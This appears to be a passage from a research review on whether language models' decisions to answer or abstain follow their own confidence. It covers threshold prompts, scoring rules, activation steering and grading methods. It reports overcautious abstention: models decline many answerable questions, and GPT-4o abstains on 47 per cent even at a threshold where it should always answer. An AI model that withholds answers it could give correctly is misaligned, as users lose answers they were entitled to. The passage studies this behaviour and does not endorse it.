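Neither average describes a typical model well, since regret across the 12 models ranged from −0.290 to +0.188 against P(True) and from −0.226 to +0.164 against P(IK). Some of that spread must be noise. The final version of Tulu 3 declined about 50 of the 1,000 questions at a threshold of .75, so a regret of 0.068 there would amount to three or four answers. Part of the spread also reflects the quality of the signals. The −0.290 came from the middle training stage of OLMo 2, where P(True) was not so hard to beat because its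 AUROC was .68, compared with .77 for P(IK).

Moon also compared the decisions with stated confidence. For each threshold, the measure is the share of questions answered when stated confidence was above the threshold minus the share answered when it was below. A model that followed its stated confidence exactly would score 1, and one that ignored it would score 0. The average over the ten models with enough data was 0.062 (interval 0.029 to 0.095). The link is real but weak, far weaker than the one Koriat and Goldsmith found in students.

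A plain agreement rate would not have shown this. The table shows how three final versions behaved at a threshold of .9, as percentages of questions.

| Model | Decision agrees with stated confidence | Answered despite low confidence | Declined despite high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 96 | 1 | 3 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 65 | 34 | 1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 39 | 1 | 60 |

Tulu 3 looks almost perfectly consistent only because it nearly always reported confidence above .9 and nearly always answered, which left hardly any questions that could have revealed an inconsistency. OLMo 3 also reported high confidence on nearly everything but declined most of the questions. SmolLM3 reported lower confidence and answered anyway. These models therefore don't share one bias that a single correction to stated confidence would fix.

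### A cue that ignores the penalty can still select

When the prompt contained the line naming "I abstain" as a reply, the same models answered only 7 to 9 per cent of the questions, whatever the threshold. They got 81 to 84 per cent of those answers right, compared with 35 to 61 per cent when they were forced to answer.

That comparison alone has the weakness described above, so Moon also ran an exploratory analysis that matched coverage. For each model, it took the questions the model answered under the abstention line and an equal number with the highest P(True), then graded the forced answers to both sets. The table gives averages over the 12 models, out of 500 questions.

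| Threshold in the prompt | Questions answered | Accuracy if chosen at random | Accuracy on questions the models answered | Accuracy on questions chosen by P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .5 | 37 | .47 | .85 | .89 |
| .75 | 45 | .47 | .85 | .87 |
| .9 | 41 | .47 | .85 | .87 |

P(True) was ahead by 2 to 4 points, but every interval included zero. With around 40 answers per model, the analysis could easily have missed a modest difference. The gap between .47 and .85, however, is far too large to be chance. The models kept answers they were likely to get right, even though the number they kept barely depended on the threshold. This rules out indiscriminate caution, but a caution cue could still have led the models to drop the answers they ranked as least likely to be right.

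The averages also show how much the choice of estimator matters at such low coverage. At a threshold of .75, a model that keeps 45 of 500 answers with .85 accuracy drops 455, of which roughly 57 per cent are wrong. That is barely above the base error rate of 53 per cent, so by this estimator the models hardly select at all. The AUROC of the decisions is also low, at about .57. But d′ is near 1, higher than for the invented model with its AUROC of .67. A user can therefore treat an answer from one of these models as strong evidence that it is correct, but learns almost nothing from an abstention about whether the model would have been wrong.

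What the models use to select remains open, since a difficulty prior could explain these results as well as self-knowledge could.

### Applying the threshold from outside

If a model's confidence ranks its answers reasonably well but its decisions don't follow the threshold, an external rule can apply the threshold instead. Moon's rule gives the forced answer when recalibrated P(True) exceeds t and abstains otherwise. The table compares that rule with the models' own decisions under the abstention line, on the same 500 questions. Scores use the scale that rewards abstaining and are shown as the difference from always abstaining. The last column is the score for answering exactly the questions the model gets right.

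| t | Coverage, line / external | Accuracy, line / external | Score, line / external | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .5 | .07 / .46 | .82 / .71 | .025 / .092 | .237 |
| .75 | .09 / .17 | .84 / .82 | .008 / .012 | .119 |
| .9 | .08 / .04 | .81 / .89 | −.005 / .001 | .047 |

At t = .5 the external rule was clearly better, by 0.067 points per question, and it was better for each of the 12 models. Its answers were less accurate than those given under the line (71 per cent right against 82 per cent), but it scored higher because it answered more than six times as many questions, most of them worth answering at that threshold. At .75 the difference could be zero. At .9 it was barely positive, and regrading about three replies per model would erase it. Both policies also scored well below a perfect choice of which questions to answer, so there are many right answers that neither P(True)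 nor the models' own decisions can identify.

The models chose which questions to answer about as well as P(True) did at matched coverage, so the external rule's gain probably comes from a better-placed cut-off, which depends on the recalibration. When Moon fitted the recalibration on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the rule answered 29 per cent of the questions at t = .75 and scored 0.071 below the abstention line. With the recalibration fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the rule was too cautious but still beat the line by 0.104 at t = .5. Recalibration only stretches or compresses the scale, so it doesn't change how P(True) ranks the answers. The selectivity carries over to a new set of questions to the extent that P(True) ranks the answers well, but the right cut-off may not carry over.

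The rule also needs graded answers to learn from. For the final version of OLMo 3 7B at t = .75, recalibrating on 100 graded answers lost 0.042 points per question on the penalty scale, where always abstaining scores 0. Recalibrating on 200 gained 0.023 points, and recalibrating on 2,540 gained 0.036.

### One score for every threshold

All of these scores depend on which thresholds the researcher picks. One can avoid the choice by imagining that the rule applies a model's stated confidence s at every threshold between 0 and 1, and adding up the results. The rule gives the answer at every threshold below s and abstains above it. On the penalty scale, a right answer earns 1 at each threshold below s, for a total of s. A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) at each of them, and the total is

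s + ln(1 − s),

which is always negative for s above 0. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected total is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). Its slope in s is 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), which is zero exactly when s = p. Reporting one's true credence is therefore the best policy. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, and Moon notes that such rules are mixtures of threshold scores like the ones in the prompts.

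This total reflects how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, which AUROC does not measure. A model that is right on 60 per cent of questions and reports .95 confidence on all of them scores .95 + .4 × ln(.05) = −0.25 per question. A model with the same accuracy that reports .60 on all of them scores +0.23. Both have an AUROC of .5, since their confidence is the same on right and wrong answers, but the second model's confidence wouldn't lead anyone to take bets that its accuracy doesn't justify. A model with the same accuracy that reported 1 on every right answer and 0 on every wrong one would score .60.

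The result depends on the scale. On the abstention-reward scale, the same sum comes to s − s²/2 for a right answer and −s²/2 for a wrong one. Averaged over questions, that is half the difference between accuracy and the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A wrong answer at .99 confidence loses 0.49 points on this scale and 3.6 on the penalty scale, so the total on the penalty scale depends heavily on thresholds near 1.

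A score of this kind grades only the model's confidence. To grade its decisions too, one can ask the model the same questions at a range of stated thresholds and average the scores its answers and abstentions earn. If its confidence scores well but its decisions score badly at the same thresholds, the model has useful information that it isn't acting on. The four frontier models that scored worse at the higher thresholds than they would have by always abstaining may have had this problem, or their confidence may have been poor too. We can't tell which from their abstentions alone.

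### When the forced answer is a different answer

The procedure assumes that the forced answer is the one the model would have given. This was nearly true in the first experiment by Koriat and Goldsmith, who found that only 1.1 per cent of the students' answers changed between the two tests and excluded those. Language models change their answers much more often.

Answer drift can bias selectivity in either direction. Suppose that in the invented example, the model gave the right answer under the penalty prompt to six of the 12 questions that it kept at λ = 3 but got wrong when forced to answer. The replies a user sees would then have an accuracy of .88, while the forced answers to the same questions have an accuracy of .76. The improvement is real, but it doesn't come from which questions the model dropped. A model that reasons longer when it reads about a penalty could improve in this way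 without being selective at all.

Moon set up two checks for drift before grading. One uses only questions on which the model's answer without any rule matches its forced answer. The other scores each answered question by the reply the model actually gave. On average, the checks changed the regret figures as follows.

| Regret against | Main analysis | Unchanged answers only | Scored by the actual reply |
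|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +0.068 | +0.013 | +0.148 |
| P(IK) | −0.059 | +0.079 | +0.021 |

Both checks reverse the sign with P(IK). Restricting the analysis to unchanged answers also leaves some models with very little data, and their regrets against P(True) range from −0.571 to +0.500. Moon calls the comparison fragile, which seems right. The data don't establish whether these models choose better or worse than their own confidence signals.

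A third check flagged any model whose replies under a threshold matched its forced replies less than 90 per cent of the time. It was useless because it compared the exact text, and every model failed it. The final version of OLMo 3 never repeated itself word for word. A better check would have a grader judge whether two replies give the same answer.

### Deciding what counts as an abstention

Without the abstention line, a model may decline a question implicitly, by talking around the subject or reaching the length limit before it answers. Moon's main grader, a language model, read the whole reply and judged whether it attempted an answer. A second, mechanical grader looked for phrases such as "I don't know" or "not sure" in the first sentence and counted everything else as an attempt.

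For the final version of OLMo 3 at t = .75, the language model and the phrase search disagreed on about a fifth of 1,000 replies. The language model counted 143 replies as abstentions that the phrase search counted as answers, and only 18 per cent of the forced answers to those questions were right. Whether OLMo 3 avoided many errors or made them therefore depends on how those replies are coded. Its score on the penalty scale was −0.23 with the main grader, but −0.54 when the phrase search identified abstentions and the forced answers determined correctness. Almost all of the difference came from the coding of abstentions.

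The OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 models declared almost no abstentions in the first sentence. The phrase search found so few abstentions that selection regret could be calculated for only four of the 12 models. For those four, regret against P(True) rose from +0.097 to +0.296, and regret against P(IK) rose from +0.002 to +0.172. The link to stated confidence, measured on 11 models, fell from weakly positive to −0.032.

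Human checking supports using a language model as the grader. Moon labelled 240 randomly chosen replies without knowing which model had written them or how the graders had marked them, and settled disagreements with a second rater, an instance of Claude. The main grader agreed with the final labels on 97 per cent of replies, a second language-model grader on 95 per cent, and the mechanical grader on 84 per cent. On 60 replies chosen because the main and mechanical graders disagreed, the main grader matched the labels on 87 per cent and the mechanical grader on 10 per cent. This is good evidence about the average reply but weaker evidence about regret, which depends on a few dozen replies per model. Nobody has recalculated the regrets with the second language-model grader on every reply.

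A grader that reads the whole reply can also mistake truncated replies for abstentions. Moon tested an unfinished version of SmolLM3 that exceeded the length limit in 99 per cent of its replies. The grader treated most of the truncated replies as abstentions, and the answers it did accept were right 90 per cent of the time. The model therefore got a positive score at t = .75, better than all 12 of the main models. This looks like excellent selectivity, but the model had mostly failed to finish its replies. Scoring truncated replies once as abstentions and once as errors exposes this problem. Moon did this for the 12 main models, and their scores at that threshold were negative either way.

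With the abstention line, each reply is either a short answer or "I abstain", which nearly removes the coding problem. The two graders disagreed about abstention on only 0.4 per cent of these replies. But the line also makes the models abstain far more often, and without it their replies are hard to code. The only way to find out whether a conclusion about selectivity holds under both wordings is to run both and grade a sample from each by hand.

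## Tests of whether the model's confidence causes the abstention

Testing whether low confidence causes abstention or only accompanies it requires changing the confidence itself. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues altered a model's internal activity while it was deciding whether to answer, and concluded that confidence drives abstention. Moon instead wrote the probability of being correct into the prompt, so the model didn't need to estimate it, but Moon's models still barely applied the abstention threshold.

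### Measuring confidence before the model can abstain

Kumaran's group turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. In Phase 1, the model had to pick one. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to its pick. Because these raw probabilities were much too high, they corrected them with a single scaling factor fitted on another 1,000 questions. They call the result calibrated confidence. In a separate prompt, they measured a form of stated confidence by showing the model its answer and asking it to choose one of ten labels for its chance of being right, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

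Later phases used the same questions but added abstaining as a fifth option. Phase 1 didn't have that option, so a decision to abstain can't have lowered the confidence measured there. The models were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Next 80B. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B but excluded it from the analysis because it abstained on only 4 per cent of questions in Phase 2, so their conclusions cover only models that abstain fairly often when a prompt invites them to.

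### A warning without a number

The Phase 2 prompt told the model to be very careful because some questions might have no correct answer among the options. If it saw no clearly correct answer, it should choose 5, since "It's better to be safe than sorry". Every question did have a correct option. The prompt mentions no points and no threshold, so it is close to a placebo caution instruction. But it also gives the model a reason to doubt that the options include a correct answer, as Kim and Jung's "none correct" instruction did, and telling a model to look for a clearly correct answer more or less asks it to consult its confidence.

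GPT-4o declined to answer 56.6 per cent of the questions. We can't tell how much of this came from the warning, because no phase offered the fifth option with neutral wording. Ling and colleagues found that an extra option can raise abstention without any warning.

The researchers then tried to predict each abstention from GPT-4o's calibrated confidence and three kinds of rival predictor:

- how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs with the options shuffled, as a measure of difficulty
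- how closely the question matched the Wikipedia text that a search returned for it
- ten numbers summarising the question's topic and wording

With all the predictors on a common scale, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of any other predictor. The most useful comparison is with difficulty. If GPT-4o had declined the kinds of question it usually gets wrong, without judging its answer on that occasion, the 20-run difficulty score should have predicted its abstentions well. Difficulty alone scored .019 and confidence alone .106 on a measure of fit where 0 is no better than knowing the overall abstention rate and 1 is perfect.

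Even so, .106 is low, and all the predictors together reached only .139. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about .77. The fitted curve predicts that it would still decline about a third of the questions at a confidence of .90 and answer about a fifth of them at .50. An agent with fixed credences and a threshold of .77 would act as if the penalty for an error were 3.3 points. The same warning corresponds to a penalty of about 2.9 points for DeepSeek, 2.1 for Qwen and 0.6 for Gemma, so the amount of caution it produced varied widely between models.

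The graded answers also suggest that confidence and abstention were only loosely linked. GPT-4o was right on 63.7 per cent of the questions when it had to answer. In Phase 2 it answered 30.0 per cent correctly and 13.4 per cent wrongly, and abstained on the other 56.6 per cent. If its answers stayed the same between the phases, it would have been right on about 60 per cent of the questions it skipped, compared with 69.1 per cent of those it answered. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 5.4 points higher than when it had to answer them all. That is about three times the change that random abstention typically produces, so GPT-4o was selective, but only slightly.

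The other models were similar. The table gives percentages calculated from the shares of right, wrong and declined questions, except for the AUROC of calibrated confidence in the last column. (The paper gives 60.5 and 73.1 per cent for Gemma's and Qwen's accuracy on the questions they answered, which don't match its own shares.)

| Model | Right when forced | Declined | Given answers right | Dropped answers right, if unchanged | AUROC |
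|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64 | 57 | 69 | 60 | .75 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55 | 27 | 57 | 50 | .63 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68 | 82 | 77 | 66 | .68 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 66 | 44 | 71 | 59 | .70 |

The paper's main text gives an AUROC of .90 for GPT-4o's calibrated confidence, but a supplementary table for the 1,000 test questions gives .746. If confidence follows the bell curves that Higham assumed for exam candidates, and the 56.6 per cent of answers with the lowest confidence are dropped, the remaining answers would be right about 94 per cent of the time with an AUROC of .90 and about 82 per cent with .746. The lower figure is more plausible because the regression results imply that GPT-4o's confidence had a standard deviation of about .19, and calibrated confidence with that spread would have an AUROC of about .73.

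GPT-4o's 69 per cent is still well below 82. Most of the shortfall comes from the looseness of the fitted rule. Even with calibrated confidence, a rule that loose would produce answers that were right about 72 per cent of the time. Answer drift may explain some of the rest, since GPT-4o's Phase 1 choice was still its most probable real option on only 82 per cent of questions in Phase 2.

Some of the looseness comes from a second, less accurate signal, the model's stated confidence. GPT-4o's stated confidence was hardly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC .546), yet it predicted abstention about as well as calibrated confidence did. In all four models, the two measures together predicted abstention better than either did alone. A model that acts partly on a poor estimate of its own accuracy will withhold many right answers, so GPT-4o's weak selectivity isn't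 evidence that it ignored its confidence. The same was true of Koriat and Goldsmith's students on deceptive questions.

### Steering the model's internal activity

Phase 2 shows only a correlation. For Phase 3, the researchers used activation steering, which requires access to a model's internals, so they ran it on the open model Gemma. As a model processes a prompt, each layer updates a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at a chosen layer, which shifts the model's later computation in one direction.

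To build the vector, the researchers took Phase 2 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. For each, they calculated a margin, the probability of Gemma's best real option minus the probability of the abstain option. They averaged the activations at the end of the prompt over 25 high-margin questions and over 25 low-margin questions, then subtracted the low-margin average from the high-margin one. Adding this vector should make Gemma more confident, and subtracting it should make it less so.

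They tested the vector on 500 other questions with the Phase 2 prompt. Gemma abstained on about 28 per cent without steering, 66.5 per cent at the strongest setting towards low confidence, and 7.0 per cent at the strongest setting towards high confidence. The questions and wording were the same throughout, so something in the vector caused the change.

The vector may encode Gemma's tendency to abstain rather than its confidence. The margin includes the probability of the abstain option, so the low-margin questions are those Gemma answered but nearly declined. If the vector does encode that tendency, the experiment shows only that pushing a model towards abstaining makes it abstain.

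The average probabilities in the two groups are partial evidence against this objection. In the high-margin group, the best real option averaged .64 and the abstain option .12, compared with .29 and .27 in the low-margin group. If the groups had differed only in willingness to abstain, the best option's share of the probability given to the four real options would have been about the same in both. It was about .73 in the high-margin group and .40 in the low-margin group, so the vector also contains a difference in confidence between the real options. We can't tell from this which part of the vector changed how often the model abstained.

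Kumaran's group also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate quantity. They attributed 67.1 per cent of the effect to "confidence redistribution", the change in the best real option's probability minus the change in the abstain option's, and another 26.2 per cent to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision.

The 67 per cent share doesn't resolve the objection. Gemma always gave the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the abstain option was more probable than the best real one. The intermediate quantity in the analysis is the change in the gap between those two probabilities, and anything that changes abstention in this set-up has to change that gap, whether it works through credence or through caution. Without steering, the gap averaged .37 − .25 = .12. Each unit of steering moved it by about .11, so two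 units in either direction would bring it to about −.10 or +.34, which is consistent with abstention on most questions at one end and on few at the other. Adjusting for question difficulty gave nearly the same share (71.0 per cent) but doesn't fix this problem.

The researchers also point out that when the vector raised the probability of the best real option, it lowered that of the abstain option. This would happen under either explanation, because the probabilities add up to 1. If steering only cut the abstain option's probability from .25 to .10, the best real option would rise from .37 to about .44. A better check is the best option's share of the four real options' total probability, which would change if confidence changed but not if only willingness to abstain did. The researchers used such shares to compare Phases 1 and 2, but their steering analysis uses the unadjusted probabilities.

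Steering raised Gemma's coverage from 33.5 to 93 per cent, but the accuracy of its answers fell only from 59.2 to 53.7 per cent, so the added answers were right about half the time. Steering can't teach Gemma any facts, so a real increase in its confidence would also have added many wrong answers. But if Gemma had answered the 33.5 per cent of questions with the highest calibrated confidence, its accuracy would have been roughly 66 per cent rather than 59.2. Whatever state the vector controls, it carries little information about which answers are right.

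Another result in the paper suggests that Gemma has an abstention signal separate from its measured confidence. The researchers recorded its activations in Phase 1, just before it answered and before it had the option to abstain. After they removed what both confidence measures could explain, the activations still predicted which questions Gemma would decline in Phase 2, with an AUROC of .77. Any information the activations held about correctness, beyond the confidence measures, didn't predict abstention (.51). The vector came from the same point in the prompt, so it may well have included this signal.

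A cleaner experiment would build the vector from Phase 1, where there was no abstain option to contaminate it. A linear formula applied to Gemma's Phase 1 activations explained 58 per cent of the variance in calibrated confidence and 39 per cent in stated confidence, so its confidence was readable there. The researchers preferred Phase 2 because they wanted the confidence signal that operates when the model can abstain, and steering vectors usually work best in the context they came from. But if a Phase 1 vector still changed both abstention and stated confidence, that would be much stronger evidence that credence caused the abstention. Comparing it with a caution vector, built from the same questions with and without the "better to be safe than sorry" warning, would also help.

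### Thresholds in the prompt

In Phase 4, the prompt gave a threshold T, which varied from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. It told the model to rate privately the probability that its answer was correct, to give the answer if it was more than T per cent confident, and otherwise to reply "5". The prompt didn't mention any penalty, so the model didn't have to convert points into a threshold.

For GPT-4o, the fitted rule is approximately

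log odds of answering = (−97.6 + 1.80 × confidence − T)/31.0,

with confidence in per cent. The paper calls −97.6 the shift, 1.80 the scale and 31.0 the policy temperature, which measures how gradually the model switches from answering to abstaining. A fixed-credence agent with some noise would have a shift of 0 and a scale of 1. The shift is a general-caution term like α in the log-odds formula used earlier, and the other two terms are the responses to confidence and threshold.

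Taken literally, −97.6 overstates the caution, because it is the value at zero confidence, and with four options the model's favourite has a probability of at least 25 per cent. At a confidence of 64 per cent, about GPT-4o's average accuracy, the rule makes answering and abstaining equally likely at a threshold of about 18, so GPT-4o behaves as though its confidence were 46 points lower than it is. The gap is 34 points at 80 per cent confidence and still 18 points at 100 per cent.

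The caution is clearest at low thresholds. A threshold of 10 is below that minimum of 25, so a fixed-credence agent should always answer, yet, as Moon notes, GPT-4o abstained on 47 per cent of the questions. This may be partly because "5" in this phase meant "seek the advice of an oracle LLM". The prompt set no penalty for asking the oracle, so an agent that wanted the right answer might ask for help however confident it was.

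GPT-4o did respond to the threshold, however. For a question with 64 per cent confidence, the fitted rule implies that it abstains about 44 per cent of the time at a threshold of 10 and 91 per cent at a threshold of 90. Only the number changed between these prompts, so the difference is a response to the threshold, and it is about as strong as the response to confidence. The answers GPT-4o gave were right only about 1.1 percentage points more often for every 10 points added to the threshold.

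All three influences appear in the other models too, in different proportions. The last column shows the threshold at which a model with 80 per cent confidence is equally likely to answer or abstain.

| Model | Scale | Shift | Balance point at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 54 |

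DeepSeek answers questions of average difficulty too readily. Its balance point looks nearly ideal here because it leaves out the fitted effect of question difficulty, which adds about 21 points for such questions.

Confidence measured in Phase 1 still predicted abstention across the thresholds, so the researchers conclude that the threshold changed the models' decision rule and left their confidence essentially unchanged. But credences that changed with the stakes would produce the same result if the answers kept the same ranking by confidence. The researchers didn't ask for stated confidence under each threshold, which could have revealed such changes.

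### How the researchers chose Gemma's prompt

With the Phase 4 prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5 per cent of questions until the threshold reached 80, and on only about 34 per cent above that. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and 13 of them produced more than 80 per cent abstention at a threshold of 100. For the main experiment they used the paraphrase that produced the most abstention at that threshold, 100 per cent.

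This criterion seems reasonable. No confidence can exceed 100 per cent, so a model that follows the instruction should always abstain at that threshold, even without using its confidence. The researchers therefore chose a prompt that Gemma obeyed at one extreme, without selecting for the use of confidence at the thresholds in between.

The choice of prompt wording affects the comparison between models. The scale is the response to confidence divided by the response to the threshold, and a prompt that raises abstention to 100 per cent will tend to show a strong response to the threshold. Gemma's low scale of 0.66 may therefore be partly due to the chosen wording. The experiment shows that Gemma can respond to a threshold under some wordings, but it is a poor guide to how strongly Gemma usually responds.

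### Supplying the probability

Moon's probe tests what a model does once it has an estimate of its chance of being correct. Moon shows the model a question and the answer it gave when it couldn't abstain, and tells it that this answer has a c per cent chance of being correct. The prompt also includes the scoring rule, with a threshold of .5, .75 or .9, and asks whether to give the answer or abstain. The model replies with a letter, and Moon averages the probability of "give" over both orders of the options. The values of c were 20, 40, 60, 70, 80, 85 and 95, and each of the 12 main models saw 50 questions.

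At c = 60, 70, 80 and 85, the rule requires giving the answer when t is .5 and withholding it when t is .9. At c = 20, 40 and 95, it requires the same choice at both thresholds. Moon's score is the average fall in the probability of giving the answer between t = .5 and t = .9 for the first group of c values, minus the average fall for the second. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1. A model scores 0 if it ignores the threshold, or if a higher threshold makes it equally more reluctant to answer at every value of c.

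The 12 models averaged 0.037. Noise alone doesn't explain a score that low, since the noisy fixed-credence agent described earlier would score 0.22. The final version of OLMo 3 7B scored highest, at 0.093. Without any rule, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when the stated probability was .33. Adding the rule with t = .5 moved that point to .55, and raising t to .9 moved it only to .68. As in Moon's main experiment, adding a rule had more effect than raising the threshold by .40.

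The probe is harder to interpret for some models, because a model may have its own opinion about the answer and the prompt gives no source for the stated probability. The OLMo 3 models relied almost entirely on the stated number, but the Tulu 3 models weighted it about equally with their own P(True). A model that partly discounts a number from an unknown source isn't necessarily failing to apply the threshold.

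When Moon removed the question and answer, and told the model only that it had a candidate answer to a quiz question, the average score rose to 0.182, and the score of the final version of Tulu 3 rose from 0.053 to 0.479. Wu and colleagues similarly found that models handle the stakes much better when they don't also have to deal with a question. Moon used only one wording for each combination of probability and threshold, so the exact figures could depend on that wording.

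Two larger models did better with the question present, with Qwen3-14B scoring 0.46 and Phi-4 0.31 on 20 questions each. Yet raising the threshold from .5 to .9 had hardly changed how often they declined to answer under the line that named "I abstain". Fixed credences could produce this if almost none of them lay between .5 and .9. But Qwen3-14B's decisions can't have followed its stated confidence, because it stated a confidence of at least .9 for 87 per cent of its answers and declined 63 per cent of the questions at a threshold of .5. Apparently, a model can compare two numbers given in a prompt but not make the same comparison when it has to supply one of them.

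### How both results can hold

The two studies partly measure different things. Phases 2 and 3 test whether confidence affects which questions a model declines, while Moon's probe tests whether the threshold determines how much confidence a model requires before it answers. A model can abstain selectively without responding to the threshold, as Moon's small models did with the line that named "I abstain".

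Phase 4 seems to contradict Moon, because abstention in Phase 4 rose steadily with the threshold. Some of the contrast comes from how the response is measured. If the rules fitted in Phase 4 are applied to Moon's stated probabilities, leaving out question difficulty, GPT-4o's rule would score about 0.10 on the probe, almost the same as OLMo 3, and none of the four would reach 0.2. A gradual response to the threshold is easy to detect in 11,000 decisions, but it scores low on a scale where only a sharp switch scores 1. The calculation assumes that a model would treat a probability in the prompt like its own confidence, which Moon's results give some reason to doubt.

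The results still differ. Between thresholds of 50 and 90, the rule fitted to GPT-4o predicts that abstention on a typical question rises from about 74 to 91 per cent, whereas abstention among Moon's 12 main models stayed level or fell. Model size may be one reason. Kumaran's models range from 27 billion to 671 billion parameters where the number is public, compared with 3 to 8 billion for Moon's main models, and in three families the larger model scored higher on the probe. The instructions also differ, because the Phase 4 prompt tells the model to estimate its probability first and then compare it with the threshold, while Moon's rule leaves those steps to the model.

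Wording can matter this much within a single model. Under the original Phase 4 prompt, Gemma hardly responded to the threshold, much like Moon's models. Under a paraphrase of that prompt, its abstention reached 100 per cent at the top threshold. Testing Moon's open models on the Phase 4 prompt and its paraphrases would show whether a change of wording can also make them respond to the threshold.

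## Tests of whether one belief explains many decisions

Every experiment so far has tested only whether a model gives an answer or withholds it. A degree of belief should affect other choices too. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of rain should pack an umbrella, put off a picnic and accept an even bet on rain, and an observer could roughly estimate her confidence from those choices. If one number per question similarly predicts most of what a language model does, the credence explanation of abstention becomes more plausible. Philosophers disagree about whether such a number would be a credence.

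### Whether choices can reveal a credence

On the behavioural view, an agent's credences are whatever numbers make its choices across different payoffs fit together. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles obey certain consistency rules, exactly one set of credences represents the agent as maximising expected utility. On the mentalist view, credences are real mental states that, together with desires, cause behaviour. Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that AI researchers usually mean credences in the mentalist sense. These researchers rely on what models report and how often they repeat an answer, whereas a behaviourist would look for consistent choices.

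Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. A probe, a small separate network trained on a model's activations, can predict better than chance whether a sentence is true. The activations therefore contain information about truth, but the state carrying that information need not be a belief. If a model had something like desires that happened to correlate with the truth, a probe could succeed by detecting the desires. Even a belief-like state might not come in degrees, as credences do.

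They also doubt the usual measurements of a model's confidence. A reported confidence is one random draw from several numbers the model might have produced. How often a model repeats an answer depends partly on temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. The probabilities a model computes apply to words, not to claims about the world.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, object to inferring a model's beliefs from its choices. A person who would rather have a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely, but we can infer this only because she wants the dollar. Scoring rules that pay forecasters for accuracy also rely on a desire for money. A model can't receive the payment, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside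 the model for a representation of truth that is accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used in producing its replies. Steering experiments like the one on Gemma are attempts to show that a model uses such a representation.

### A payoff as an instruction

This objection is strongest if a stated payoff is supposed to motivate the model. But a payoff can also just describe the task. A financial adviser can work out whether a bet is worth taking without receiving any of the winnings, and a model can likewise use "a wrong answer loses 3 points" to decide how to weigh errors. The model then needs only an estimate of its chance of being right and the ability to apply the rule to that estimate.

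Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, first checked whether models could apply a payoff rule when the probability was obvious. They offered seven models a bet on a fair coin at a market probability of .25 or .75 for heads. At .25, a model told to maximise its expected money should bet all $100 on heads. If its utility grows with the logarithm of its money, it should bet only a third, because each extra dollar is then worth less than the last. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash got every bet exactly right. The small open model Gemma 2 9B bet on the wrong side in two of the four versions.

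A model could pick the right side here by always betting on the cheaper one, so the sizes of the logarithmic bets are better evidence that those three models used the probability.

Even if a researcher treats payoffs as instructions, a model that reports a probability of .60 and then declines a bet that pays 2 to 1 may have either misreported its credence or failed to apply the payoff rule. The researcher needs many decisions about the same case to tell which.

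### Sixteen prompts for each case

Smolin and Wilder collected such decisions from nine models, from Google's Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, with 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, the model reads a patient's profile from a US health survey and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the social domain, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify the secret werewolves among them, and judges one player. In the scientific domain, it reads a description of a survey experiment and forecasts which of two conditions produced the higher average.

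The researchers gave the model 16 separate prompts about each case. In three, they asked how likely the event was, once as a number, once on a five-step verbal scale and once as a choice between five ranges. In one, they asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient, without mentioning stakes. In the other 12, they stated the stakes, using three wordings for each of four levels.

| Stated threshold | Equivalent bet | Equivalent cost of missing a case | Same stakes as a quiz penalty λ |
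|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | win 2, lose 1 | 2 false alarms | 0.50 |
| 20% | win 4, lose 1 | 4 false alarms | 0.25 |
| 10% | win 9, lose 1 | 9 false alarms | 0.11 |
| 5% | win 19, lose 1 | 19 false alarms | 0.05 |

An agent that maximises expected points should make the same choice under all three wordings within a row. In the third row, for example, the bet has an expected value of 9p − (1 − p) points, which is positive exactly when p is above .10.

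Smolin and Wilder then assume that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief that the event is true, lies behind all 16 replies to a case. For a yes-or-no decision, with a separate α and β for each prompt,

log odds of yes = α + β × (log odds of z).

The threshold is the value of z at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, which is where the log odds of z equal −α/β. As in the earlier formula for abstention, β sets how sharply the probability changes around the threshold. If the threshold is .10 and β is 1, the model says yes 32 per cent of the time at z = .05 and 69 per cent of the time at z = .20. If β is 2, the figures are 18 and 84 per cent. The fit requires β to be positive, so the probability of yes always rises with the belief.

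The model's reports set the scale, because the fit assumes that they equal z on average. Without the reports, α and β could absorb any shift or stretch of the scale. A fitted threshold therefore shows how high the belief has to be on the scale of the model's own reports, which may be badly calibrated.

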